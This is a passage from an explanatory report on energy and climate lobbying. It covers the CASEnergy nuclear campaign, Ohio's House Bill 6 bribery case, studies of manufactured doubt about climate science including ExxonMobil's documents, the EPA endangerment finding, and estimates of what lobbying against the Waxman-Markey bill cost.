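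Most of the press followed the blog's version. A search of a news archive in March 2007 found 302 items about nuclear power that had cited Moore since the launch. PR Watch counted only 37, or 12 percent, that mentioned his financial relationship with NEI. The *New York Times* and CBS News were among the outlets that called him an environmentalist or a founder of Greenpeace without mentioning that relationship. Burton notes that a *Times* reporter still described CASEnergy simply as "a pro-nuclear group" in 2008. However, the count covers only one spokesman, and nobody counted how often reporters disclosed the funders of antinuclear groups, so it cannot show that reporters were softer on the industry than on its opponents.

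Hill & Knowlton rejected the criticism, and one of its executives wrote to the *Columbia Journalism Review* that Moore had been "completely transparent" about the funding. Three years later, according to Burton, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a column by Moore with a biographical note that named CASEnergy and its aims but not NEI. A reporter who asked could find out who paid, but most readers never did, and the newspapers share the blame for that with the coalition.

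Even critics disagree about whether to call CASEnergy a front group. Burton does, while the longer PR Watch investigation concedes that NEI, unlike the people behind "classic front groups", admitted its part. The label still seems fair. NEI, a trade association, created the coalition and paid for everything, and a Hill & Knowlton vice-president acted as its spokesman, so it was misleading to present it as a grassroots effort.

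CASEnergy worked largely in the states, where a local endorsement could count for more than it would in Washington. In Iowa, about 15 Democratic members of the state House backed it. One legislator said they did not necessarily expect the state to get another reactor. Iowa votes early in presidential contests, so its politicians could press candidates on national energy policy.

The coalition's central claim, that operating reactors emit no greenhouse gases, was correct no matter who paid for the campaign. The campaign's main weakness was that it left out construction costs, which worried investors in 2006 and could make a reactor a bad investment despite its climate benefits.

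### Ohio's House Bill 6

In Ohio, the utility FirstEnergy wanted electricity customers across the state to subsidise two nuclear plants on Lake Erie, which its subsidiary said it would otherwise close. FirstEnergy secretly put about $60 million into a scheme led by Larry Householder, a Republican legislator. Most of the money went through Generation Now, a "social welfare" nonprofit that Householder covertly controlled and that did not have to name its donors.

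The money helped elect Householder's allies in 2018, and they made him speaker of the Ohio House. In 2019 the legislature passed House Bill 6, which promised the plants more than $1 billion. When opponents began collecting signatures for a referendum to repeal it, a group called Ohioans for Energy Security ran advertisements urging people not to sign and warning that the Chinese government was moving in on Ohio's electricity grid. The weak evidence for this claim was that a Chinese state-owned bank had helped finance gas plants in the state. Generation Now paid for the campaign, so viewers couldn't know that a utility was behind it. The petition did not get enough signatures to force a referendum.

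In March 2023 a federal jury convicted Householder and Matt Borges, a lobbyist and former chair of the state Republican Party, of racketeering conspiracy. Householder received 20 years in prison, and Borges received five for helping to undermine the repeal effort. FirstEnergy had admitted its part in 2021 and agreed to pay $230 million.

Prosecutors had to prove bribery, meaning that Householder took the money given to Generation Now in return for official action. Anonymous giving was not in itself the crime. His lawyer, Bradley (2025), argued to the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that a political contribution is criminal only if the candidate and the donor make an "explicit" agreement to trade one thing for another. The Justice Department replied that these cases were poor ones in which to settle the question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Ohio House Speaker’s RICO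 Conviction Should Stand, DOJ Says* (2026).

On 27 April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeals, which leaves the convictions standing but does not decide how explicit a corrupt bargain must be. AP (2026) reported that Householder would resume seeking a presidential pardon. Other cases continue. *Ex-FirstEnergy Execs Face New Bribery Charges After Mistrial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that an Ohio grand jury brought new state charges accusing two former executives of bribing a utility regulator, after a jury deadlocked on the earlier charges.

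Without the bargain, the same advertisements from the same anonymous donor would probably have been legal, and undisclosed donors have since used similar nonprofits in campaigns over AI laws. Ohio also unintentionally tested the claim that the plants needed rescuing. A court blocked the nuclear charge before customers began paying it, and legislators revoked that part of the law in 2021, as Kowalski recounts for Canary Media, but both plants stayed open.

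### Does it matter who is speaking?

Concealing a sponsor is worthwhile only if audiences respond to the source as well as the message. Michael Pfau and colleagues tested front groups in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (2007). Participants read messages from groups whose names hid a corporate sponsor. The messages moved opinion in the sponsor's direction, at least in the short term. When the researchers revealed the sponsor, the gains disappeared and participants' opinion of the sponsor fell sharply. Warning people in advance also gave some protection against the messages' influence.

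Election advertising follows a similar pattern. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, found that an attack advertisement from an unknown group worked better than one from a candidate. When people were told about the group's donors, its advertisement worked only about as well as the candidate's. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013) also found that information about donors weakened an outside group's attack. In experiments like these, the researchers showed everyone the disclosure, whereas most of Moore's readers would have had to look it up.

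A speaker's identity can matter even when no money is involved. In *Agreement and Trust*, Lybecker, McBeth and Sargent (2022) asked 435 people online whether human activity was warming the earth. They called those who agreed "devotees" and those who disagreed or were neutral "skeptics". Everyone read two stories about the working class. In one, climate change hurts workers most and climate laws would help them; in the other, the laws hurt them. For a random half, Organic Farmer Chris told the first story and Mechanic Pat told the second. For the other half, the narrators were swapped.

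Devotees mostly sided with whoever told the pro-climate story. When Chris told it, 82 percent sided with him, and when Pat told it, 68 percent sided with Pat. The choice of narrator therefore made a difference of about 14 points among devotees, but no statistically significant difference among skeptics. Lybecker and colleagues also report that devotees agreed with the opposing story more often when Chris told it (32 percent) than when Pat did (18 percent). Participants had to choose one narrator, so these figures are the first pair subtracted from 100 and add no new information.

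The trust ratings are more relevant to Moore. Devotees given a story they disliked rated Chris at 3.50 out of 5 for trustworthiness and Pat at 3.19. Someone who seems to be on the audience's side may keep some of its trust while telling it something unwelcome, and NEI was presumably paying for that when it hired a former Greenpeace leader. But the narrators were invented, the subject was not nuclear power, and nobody told participants that Chris was being paid. Shanahan, Birkland and colleagues, who ran a larger narrator experiment, call the narrator's effect "understudied" in the Narrative Policy Framework.

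### What brought nuclear power back

In 2005, before CASEnergy existed, Congress offered loan guarantees and tax credits for new reactors. This followed years of ordinary lobbying, on which Entergy spent $13.5 million and NEI spent $9.7 million between 1998 and 2004, according to PR Watch. Utilities applied to build more than two dozen reactors. Then fracking made gas cheap, demand for electricity stopped growing, and in 2011 three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan. Only two of the planned reactors were completed, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They were finished in 2023 and 2024, years late and at a cost of about $35 billion.

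Some environmentalists had meanwhile come to support nuclear power without being paid by the industry. In 2013 four prominent climate scientists, including James Hansen, published a letter urging environmental groups to support it. The movement remains divided, and the Sierra Club still opposes nuclear power. In California, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant agreed with environmental groups and unions in 2016 to close it by 2025, but in 2022 the legislature, worried about blackouts and emissions, voted to keep it open for up to five more years.

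Federal policy became more favorable to nuclear power under both parties. A 2022 law gave existing reactors a tax credit. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut licensing fees for advanced reactors and directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. Critics saw this mandate as a step back towards the Atomic Energy Commission, which had promoted the industry it regulated. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders that set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

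The newest pressure comes from data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that they used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. The owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut it in 2019 because it was losing money, but now plans to restart it. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years.

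Public support for nuclear energy has risen, fallen and risen again. Gallup found that 62 percent of Americans favoured it in 2010, 44 percent in 2016 and 61 percent in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that support for building more plants rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in 2025.

Support for nuclear power fell by 18 points between 2010 and 2016 while the industry went on promoting reactors as clean energy, which does not fit the idea that campaigning drove opinion. Gallup linked the 2016 low to cheap petrol, which made energy seem less urgent, and support recovered as energy prices rose. Climate concern is only part of the explanation, since Republicans worry less about climate change than Democrats do but favour nuclear power more.

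Energy prices are probably not the whole explanation in Europe either. *A computational analysis of the media coverage*, by Zeler, Rodriguez-Amat and Amir, describes the European Union's decision to label some nuclear investments "green" as a response to the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But by the paper's own timeline, the European Commission approved the label on 2 February 2022, about three weeks before the invasion. Gas was already expensive by then, but people had been arguing over the label for years. The war may have helped the label get through the European Parliament that July.

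In *Risk to Reward*, Ainsworth (2026) argues that, besides material conditions, people can see the same technology as an unacceptable hazard and then as a solution because both ways of talking about nuclear power are old and remain available. When Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called his country's exit from nuclear power a "serious strategic mistake" in 2026, he therefore did not have to invent a case for reactors. Campaigns such as CASEnergy probably helped keep the favourable view in circulation when few people were buying reactors, although nobody has measured how much they helped.

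Lobbying's effect on particular laws is clearer than its effect on nuclear power's general recovery. FirstEnergy's money plainly helped to pass House Bill 6. Microsoft's need for a large, steady supply of low-carbon electricity better explains its contract, and that need would have been just as great without Patrick Moore's columns.

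## Manufactured doubt: the dispute over climate science

CASEnergy's publicity often left out who was paying for it, but its main claim was true. Critics make the more serious accusation that oil and coal companies told the public climate science was unsettled long after the companies' own scientists had advised them that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet.

People manufacture doubt when they deliberately create or exaggerate uncertainty about a scientific finding that they have good reason to think is sounder than they admit. They usually want to protect a product or delay a law. Showing that a statement was false is not enough to prove manufactured doubt, because the definition depends on what people knew and intended.

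| | What the speaker does | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Honest dissent | Disputes a finding and believes the objection | Says the same in private, publishes the argument and answers critics |
| Error | Repeats something false, believing it | Corrects it when someone points it out |
| Policy disagreement | Accepts the finding but opposes the proposed response | Argues about cost, fairness or who should act |
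| Manufactured doubt | Claims more uncertainty than the speaker has reason to believe in | Says something different in private, or keeps using a claim after experts have refuted it |

A scientist who takes money from an oil company may still be an honest dissenter. The term "manufactured doubt" also doesn't fit a company that publicly stresses the dangers of its own product, as some AI developers do.

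The most useful test of manufactured doubt is whether a sponsor's private and public statements conflict. Even this needs care, because the researcher who wrote a memo and the executive who approved an advertisement may have sincerely disagreed. Another test is whether the sponsor presents uncertainty only as a reason for comfort. If scientists are unsure how much the planet will warm, the result could be worse or milder than they expect.

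In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertisement called "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past sea-surface temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who produced the data, called this use of them "very misleading" because one patch of ocean cannot represent the planet.

### The tobacco precedent

In December 1953, after experiments linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York. They hired Hill & Knowlton, which later worked on CASEnergy. The following month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers and promised to pay for research. The committee they set up funded real science, much of it on causes of disease other than smoking, while its spokesmen told reporters that it was still an open question whether smoking caused cancer. In 1969 an executive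 at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades.

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway connect this campaign to the climate dispute in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), partly by tracing people who took part in both. Frederick Seitz, a physicist, advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on its research spending and helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that later disputed climate science. Another physicist, S. Fred Singer, attacked the evidence on second-hand smoke. Mobil quoted his view that the net effect of modest warming "may well be beneficial" in a 1993 advertisement called "Apocalypse No".

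Oreskes and Conway describe these men as committed Cold War anti-communists who feared that environmental regulation would lead to government control of the economy, and do not think they acted mainly for money. If so, some of the best-known doubters may have believed what they said. The charge of manufacturing doubt then fits the companies that promoted them better than it fits the men, and the comparison with tobacco is stronger for the techniques than for the motives.

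### From the Global Climate Coalition to the 1998 plan

Climate change became a major political issue in the United States in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later that year to assess the research. In 1989 oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which disputed the science in briefings and press statements and lobbied against limits on emissions.

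In 1995 the coalition's own advisers drafted a primer on climate science, co-written by Mobil, that rejected the main contrarian theories as unconvincing. The *New York Times* reported in 2009 that the coalition had left that section out of the version it circulated. In 1996 the coalition accused Benjamin Santer, the lead author of an IPCC chapter that found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, of improperly altering the text. Exxon's principal climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, had contributed to the same chapter. BP, Shell and Ford left the coalition between 1997 and 1999, and it closed in 2002.

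In 1998, after governments had agreed the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, convened a group to plan a campaign. The group included people from Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company and several conservative organisations. Its draft plan proposed recruiting scientists who were new to the public debate, training them to deal with the press, and supplying material to reporters and schools. The plan said the campaign would achieve victory when ordinary citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science and these had become part of the "conventional wisdom".

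The plan soon leaked, and how much of it the group carried out is disputed. Some uncertainties were real in 1998, especially about how fast the planet would warm and how much damage warming would do. But the group had made public uncertainty a goal regardless of what later research might find, so the plan is unusually direct evidence of intent.

Conservative think tanks did much of the public arguing. Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008) examined 141 English-language books that played down environmental problems and linked about 92 percent of the books to such think tanks. A think tank could publish a book and offer its author for interviews and congressional testimony, usually without an oil company's name attached.

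### What ExxonMobil's documents contain

In 2015 journalists published internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had discussed global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of cherry-picking and challenged the public to "read all of these documents". Supran and Oreskes (2017) responded with *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, which compared 187 documents: 32 internal ones, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and pamphlets, and 36 *New York Times* "advertorials", paid advertisements written like opinion columns. One researcher coded every document, and both independently coded a random 36 as a check, agreeing on the overall position 89 percent of the time.

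Supran and Oreskes excused doubt that was reasonable when a document was published. They allowed doubt about whether the planet was warming up to 1990, and doubt about human responsibility up to 1995, because the IPCC first reached those conclusions in those years. Among documents that took a position, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed publications and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, while 81 percent expressed doubt.

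The figure for internal documents depends heavily on that allowance. Without it, 61 percent of them express both acknowledgement and doubt, and only 17 percent express acknowledgement alone. In a 1982 briefing, for example, Exxon's staff estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by about 1.3 to 3.1°C, but wrote that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence" that the earth was already warming. Exxon's scientists expected warming but were unsure when anyone would detect it, so the slogan "Exxon knew" is too simple. Mobil's advertisements repeated the uncertainty but left out the expected warming. In 1997, two years after the IPCC had found a human influence on the climate, one advertisement claimed that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

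All but two of the internal documents predate the IPCC's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004, so the two sets come mostly from different periods. The peer-reviewed publications help fill this gap. Supran and Oreskes point out that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the company's advertisements contradicted what its scientists were saying in the same years.

Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice-president for research and development, replied for the company in the same journal. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarises his objections. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and Swarup argued that the study used Mobil's advertisements to prove Exxon inconsistent. He complained that Supran and Oreskes had read only a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection compiled by Greenpeace, and he cited a review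 that criticised their coding method.

The complaint about the sample was reasonable, and Supran and Oreskes answered it in a 2020 addendum by examining a wider set of 1,448 advertisements, most of them unrelated to climate change. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused, 72 percent expressed doubt, somewhat less than in the original sample. Over all years the share was 51 percent. From 2005 the company's advertisements increasingly discussed how to reduce emissions, which implied that there was a problem, but none explicitly stated that people were causing climate change.

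Swarup's point about the two companies is stronger for the years before the merger, because most of the internal memos were Exxon's and most of the early advertisements were Mobil's. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answers it with a 1983 Mobil status report. The report described theories in which doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C, and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. It also noted "considerable scientific uncertainty", so on its own it would be weak evidence that Mobil deceived anyone. The 1995 primer is stronger evidence, because Mobil helped to write it before running the advertisements that expressed the most doubt. After 1999 the distinction no longer matters, since the merged company employed the scientists and bought the advertisements.

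Both sides had relevant sponsors or commitments. ExxonMobil paid for the critical review to defend itself in lawsuits, and the review has not been published in a peer-reviewed journal. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study, and Supran and Oreskes have supported campaigns for investors to sell fossil fuel shares and given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. Neither side's funding shows whether the coding was right, but readers can check it against the quotations that Supran and Oreskes published for each decision.

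### How good were the company's projections?

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the company's forecasts with what happened. If the forecasts were poor, the company might reasonably have distrusted its own scientists. The study covers 16 temperature projections from seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers dated 1977 to 2003. Exxon or ExxonMobil scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from other researchers.

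Ten of the 16 projections matched later warming within the margin of error. Several projections came from the same graph, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 out of 12. On average the scientists predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as independent researchers did. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no change. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one no better than "no change" scores zero. If the planet warmed by 0.20°C per decade, a forecast of 0.15°C would score about 75 percent. The company's own models averaged 72 percent, while the three projections that Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

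These results do not show that executives in 1982 could tell which forecasts would prove right. The earliest projection, from 1977, was much too high. ExxonMobil also let its scientists publish, so not all of this work was secret. A spokesman responded in 2023 that people who say "Exxon knew" are "wrong in their conclusions", and pointed to a New York judge's 2019 ruling that cleared the company of misleading investors. That case concerned how the company accounted for the cost of future climate rules, and the judge stressed that he was not ruling on its responsibility for climate change.

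The study does undermine one public claim by Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, who wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". His company's researchers had been making them for almost two decades. They had also understood the commercial stakes early. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee about a 1980 Exxon communications plan that described the research as significant because governments might limit the burning of fossil fuels.

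### Who paid, and what the money bought

ExxonMobil was one of many donors to the organisations that disputed climate science or opposed action on it. In *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), the sociologist Robert Brulle identified 118 such organisations in the United States and used tax returns to trace the finances of 91 of them from 2003 to 2010. Their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year. He also traced $558 million in grants from 140 foundations, most of them conservative. Openly traceable grants from ExxonMobil and from foundations linked to the Koch family, who own a large oil and manufacturing business, declined after about 2007. Grants through Donors Trust, which lets donors stay anonymous, grew over the same period.

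Brulle's data do not show how much was spent on climate denial, although some news reports described the $900 million that way. Most of the organisations also worked on taxes, health care and many other subjects, and tax returns do not show how much went to each. Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* also notes that these groups and their donors often hold libertarian views, which would lead them to oppose a larger role for government even without oil money. Environmental groups had large budgets too. Matthew Nisbet (2011) estimated that they spent more on climate work in 2009 than their opponents did, although Brulle and others disputed his comparison.

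In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), Justin Farrell examined whether organisations' funding was connected to what they wrote. He mapped 4,556 people with ties to 164 organisations that had questioned climate science or policy, and collected 40,785 of the organisations' texts from 1993 to 2013. He counted an organisation as corporate-funded if it had received grants from ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations, and used software to identify topics from words that tend to appear together. Corporate-funded organisations were more likely to have produced polarising texts, and the topics they wrote about changed differently over time from those of the other organisations.

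In a companion paper, Farrell (2016) compared the organisations' language with that of news outlets, presidents and members of Congress. He used cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of numbers based on its vocabulary and gives a higher score when two lists have similar proportions. Groups with ties to the corporate donors used language closer to that of the press and politicians than other groups did.

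Neither paper can show that the money changed anyone's mind. ExxonMobil may have chosen groups that were already writing what it liked, in which case its grants helped spread their message without changing it. Similar vocabulary in the groups' writing and the news might mean that journalists borrowed from the groups, or that the groups were responding to the news.

### Newspapers and party leaders

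Readers can discount an advertorial because it carries the company's name. When a reporter quotes a sceptical scientist from a think tank, the same doubt looks like one side of a genuine debate. Journalists are taught to quote both sides, which works well for policy disagreements but can mislead readers when the evidence is lopsided.

In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined a sample of 636 news articles from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They found that about 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were warming the planet and the view that natural changes could explain it. Rachel Wetts (2020) compared press releases from businesses, advocacy groups and government bodies with national newspaper coverage, and found that about 14 percent of those opposing climate action received coverage, compared with 7 percent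 of those supporting it.

False balance later became much less common. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined nearly 5,000 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in five countries, and judged that about 90 percent represented human responsibility for warming accurately. Conservative papers were less accurate. False balance in leading newspapers may have helped spread doubt in the 1990s, but it is a poor explanation for the wide partisan divide that came later.

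In the late 1990s, roughly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, the share was more than 30 percentage points higher among Democrats. In a memo from the early 2000s, the pollster Frank Luntz had warned Republican politicians that the scientific debate was closing and urged them to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" at the centre of their argument. He later said he had been wrong.

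Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 to see what moved public concern about climate change. Party leaders' statements and votes strongly affected concern, as did the state of the economy, while publicity about scientific findings had little effect. Merkley and Stecula (2018) compared party leaders with organised sceptics as sources of the partisan divide. They found that, in more than 8,000 news stories, messages from Democratic politicians were more frequent and more consistent than those from Republicans. They suggest that many Republican voters rejected climate science because they associated it with Democrats.

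This weakens the idea that sceptical think tanks persuaded the public directly. The think tanks may still have influenced the politicians whom voters followed, or given Republicans who already disliked climate policy a respectable reason to oppose it. Both studies follow trends over time, so neither can rule out that party leaders were partly following their own voters.

### The endangerment finding

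Doubt about climate science again became central to American policy in 2025. In 2009, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" obliged the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles and supported its rules for other sources. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012.

In July 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The agency's scientific case drew on a report by five researchers chosen by Chris Wright, the energy secretary. They argued that climate models predict too much warming, that most kinds of extreme weather show no long-term trend in the United States, and that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. More than 85 climate scientists published a rebuttal of over 400 pages, accusing the five of misrepresenting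 research. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in September that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute".

Most of the five researchers had held similar views in public for years, and nobody has produced private documents in which they said otherwise. By the test of private knowledge, they look like dissenters, whether or not their arguments are sound. The government's use of them is easier to criticise, because it selected a small group with known views and the group worked in private. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of opinion.

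When the EPA completed the withdrawal on 12 February 2026, it no longer relied on the report. It argued instead that the Clean Air Act's section on vehicles covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, not through changes to the global climate. It added that Congress must clearly authorise a policy of such economic importance, a principle the Supreme Court had applied to power plants in 2022. The EPA also claimed that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate, an argument that does not require denying that emissions cause warming.

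The API, which represents the oil industry, supported withdrawing the finding for vehicles, but its president said in January 2026 that it would not support withdrawing it for stationary sources such as power plants.

Health and environmental groups challenged the withdrawal in the federal appeals court in Washington within days, and about two dozen states followed in March 2026. The challengers rely on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. When it decided that Massachusetts could sue, the Court also rejected the argument that reducing vehicle emissions would achieve too little to matter. None of the five justices in the majority is still on the Court. If judges accept the EPA's reading of the Act, a later administration would need a new law from Congress to restore the finding for vehicles, however strong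 the scientific evidence became.

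## Arguments about cost and delay: lobbying over climate laws

Many opponents of climate laws now argue about who should act, how soon and at whose expense, without disputing that the planet is warming. The EPA argued the same way about vehicle emissions.

### Arguments for delay

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) describes 12 arguments, in four groups, that accept climate change but justify doing little or nothing about it. The right-hand column below suggests what would make each kind of argument fair.

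| Group | Typical arguments | What a fair version needs |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Other countries emit more; others will take advantage if we go first; consumers should change their habits | Support for a deal that would bind the others too |
| Push weak solutions | New technology will solve the problem; incentives are enough, without taxes or bans | Evidence that the preferred measure would cut emissions enough, and in time |
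| Emphasise the downsides | The law will hurt poor people, destroy jobs or lose public support | A count of the harm from warming as well, and openness to a remedy such as rebates |
| Surrender | People will never change; it is too late | Hard to supply, since less warming does less harm than more |

The British politician Nigel Farage objected to closing smelters and refineries in a country that produces 1.8 percent of the world's carbon dioxide. He had a point, because a country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. But every small emitter can make the same argument, so anyone who makes it sincerely should want an international agreement.

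Arguments about cost are harder to judge. A British minister said a tax on flying would "hammer hard-working families", although Lamb and colleagues consider it one of the most progressive green taxes because richer people fly more. But Theda Skocpol, a political scientist who wants limits on carbon, recalls a supporter at a Harvard event saying that higher carbon prices would add "only" $25 a month to electricity bills. In Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, she says most families' worry about such increases is valid and proposes sending them the revenue as annual cheques.

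Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. They drew up the first list themselves and refined it with testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news from four countries, so their work cannot show how common each argument is or whether it persuades anyone. The label "delay" can also be unfair. Lamb and colleagues criticise a German minister who defended a low carbon price for the sake of "social peace", but in 2018 the yellow vest protests forced France to abandon a fuel tax increase. Supporters of climate action can also cause delay, for example by insisting on transformational change and rejecting anything smaller (Stern, 2020, *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*).

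### What companies spent on lobbying Congress

*The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018) estimates that organisations spent just over $2 billion, in 2016 dollars, on lobbying Congress about climate change from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying spending. Brulle searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 relevant reports. For each sector and year, he calculated the share of reports that mentioned climate and assigned the same share of the sector's lobbying budget to climate lobbying.

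Electric utilities spent the most, $554 million, or 26 percent of the total. Fossil fuel companies spent $370 million (about 18 percent) and the transport sector $252 million (12 percent). Environmental organisations accounted for about 3 percent. By these figures, fossil fuel companies and utilities together outspent environmental groups by roughly 15 to 1. Brulle's own headline ratio, about 10 to 1, compares utilities, fossil fuel companies, transport companies and general business associations with environmental groups and renewable energy companies.

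Neither ratio compares opponents of climate laws with supporters. Utilities that burned a lot of gas lobbied for limits on carbon because they expected to gain from them, while those that burned coal lobbied against them. Some companies belonged both to an alliance that supported a climate bill and to a coal group that opposed it. Brulle cites a study by Jacob Grumbach, who thinks such companies preferred no law but wanted a say in any that passed. Brulle's totals also leave out advertising, public relations and the work of volunteers.

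Lobbying spending rose and fell with the chance that Congress would act, from $58 million in 2003–04 to $716 million in 2009–10 and back down to $154 million in 2015–16. In 2013–14 members introduced 234 climate bills, nearly as many as at the peak, but spending was only $229 million because a divided government was unlikely to enact them. Heavy lobbying is therefore partly a sign that a bill has a chance of passing. The House of Representatives passed one in 2009, the year spending peaked. Brulle does not claim to measure what the money achieved.

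### The price of lobbying against Waxman-Markey

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after its two sponsors, would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050, mainly through cap and trade. Under that system the government limits total emissions, issues permits up to the limit and lets companies trade them. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 on 26 June 2009. The Senate never voted on its own version, which its leaders abandoned in July 2010.

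In "The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy" (2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure how much lobbying had hurt the bill. Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that they first inferred which companies stood to gain or lose from stock prices and a betting market on whether cap and trade would become law. If a contract that pays $1 on enactment sells for 50 cents, bettors think the chance of enactment is about 50 percent.

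Suppose investors think a company would be worth $100 million without the law and $90 million with it. If the law has a 50 percent chance of passing, they would value the company at $95 million. If bad news for the bill cuts that chance to 30 percent, they would value it at $97 million. An economist can divide the $2 million rise in value by the 20-point drop in probability, or 0.2, and infer that the law would cost the company $10 million. If the company's value had fallen on the same news, the economist would count it as a winner from the law.

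Meng and Rode then compared these gains and losses with what each company had spent on lobbying. They interpreted the pattern with a game-theoretic model in which companies spend money to change a bill's chances. Gabbatiss (2019) reports in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* that expected losers such as Marathon Oil, Boeing and Ford had more influence than expected winners such as General Electric, although the two sides spent comparable sums. Overall, the bill's chance of passing fell from 55 to 42 percent, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*.

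Earlier research had put the worldwide damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion in 2018 dollars. The rest is multiplication:

- Change in the bill's chance: 55 − 42 = 13 percentage points
- Expected damage from lobbying: 0.13 × $467 billion ≈ $60 billion

News reports that gave the figure as "13 percent" understated the estimate, because 13 percentage points is nearly a quarter of 55 percent. But even without any lobbying, the bill had a 45 percent chance of failing in the model.

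The calculation assumes, among other things, that betting prices reflected what investors believed. Few people traded these contracts, so Meng (2014), in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, could not rule out some bias. But he found that industries entitled to free permits did relatively well when the bill's odds of passing rose, which suggests that investors understood its terms.

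Another assumption is that companies with something to lose lobbied against the bill, but Ford belonged to the main business alliance for cap and trade. A company that expected the law to hurt it might still have preferred the law to EPA regulation, or might have lobbied for free permits without trying to defeat the bill.

The data cover only publicly traded companies, which accounted for about 86 percent of the spending, according to McMahon's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. They leave out environmental groups and private firms such as Koch Industries. Meng and Rode also could not fully separate the effects of lobbying from those of other events, such as the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, whose seat went to a Republican.

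The damage figure also assumes that the law would have lasted for decades and cut emissions that would otherwise have occurred. Even without the law, American emissions in 2020 were about a fifth below their 2005 level, partly because natural gas had replaced coal and partly because of the pandemic.

The result most open to doubt is that losers lobbied more effectively than winners. Meng's 2014 paper on the same bill found that an extra dollar of lobbying brought similar returns to both. If that were right, comparable spending by the two sides would largely have cancelled out. The later finding is plausible, because Congress can block a bill more easily than it can pass one, but the figure of 13 points is much less certain than its precision suggests. Meng had also analysed earlier climate bills for an environmental non-profit, as he says in *Learning from past climate policy failures*.

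### The alliance behind cap and trade

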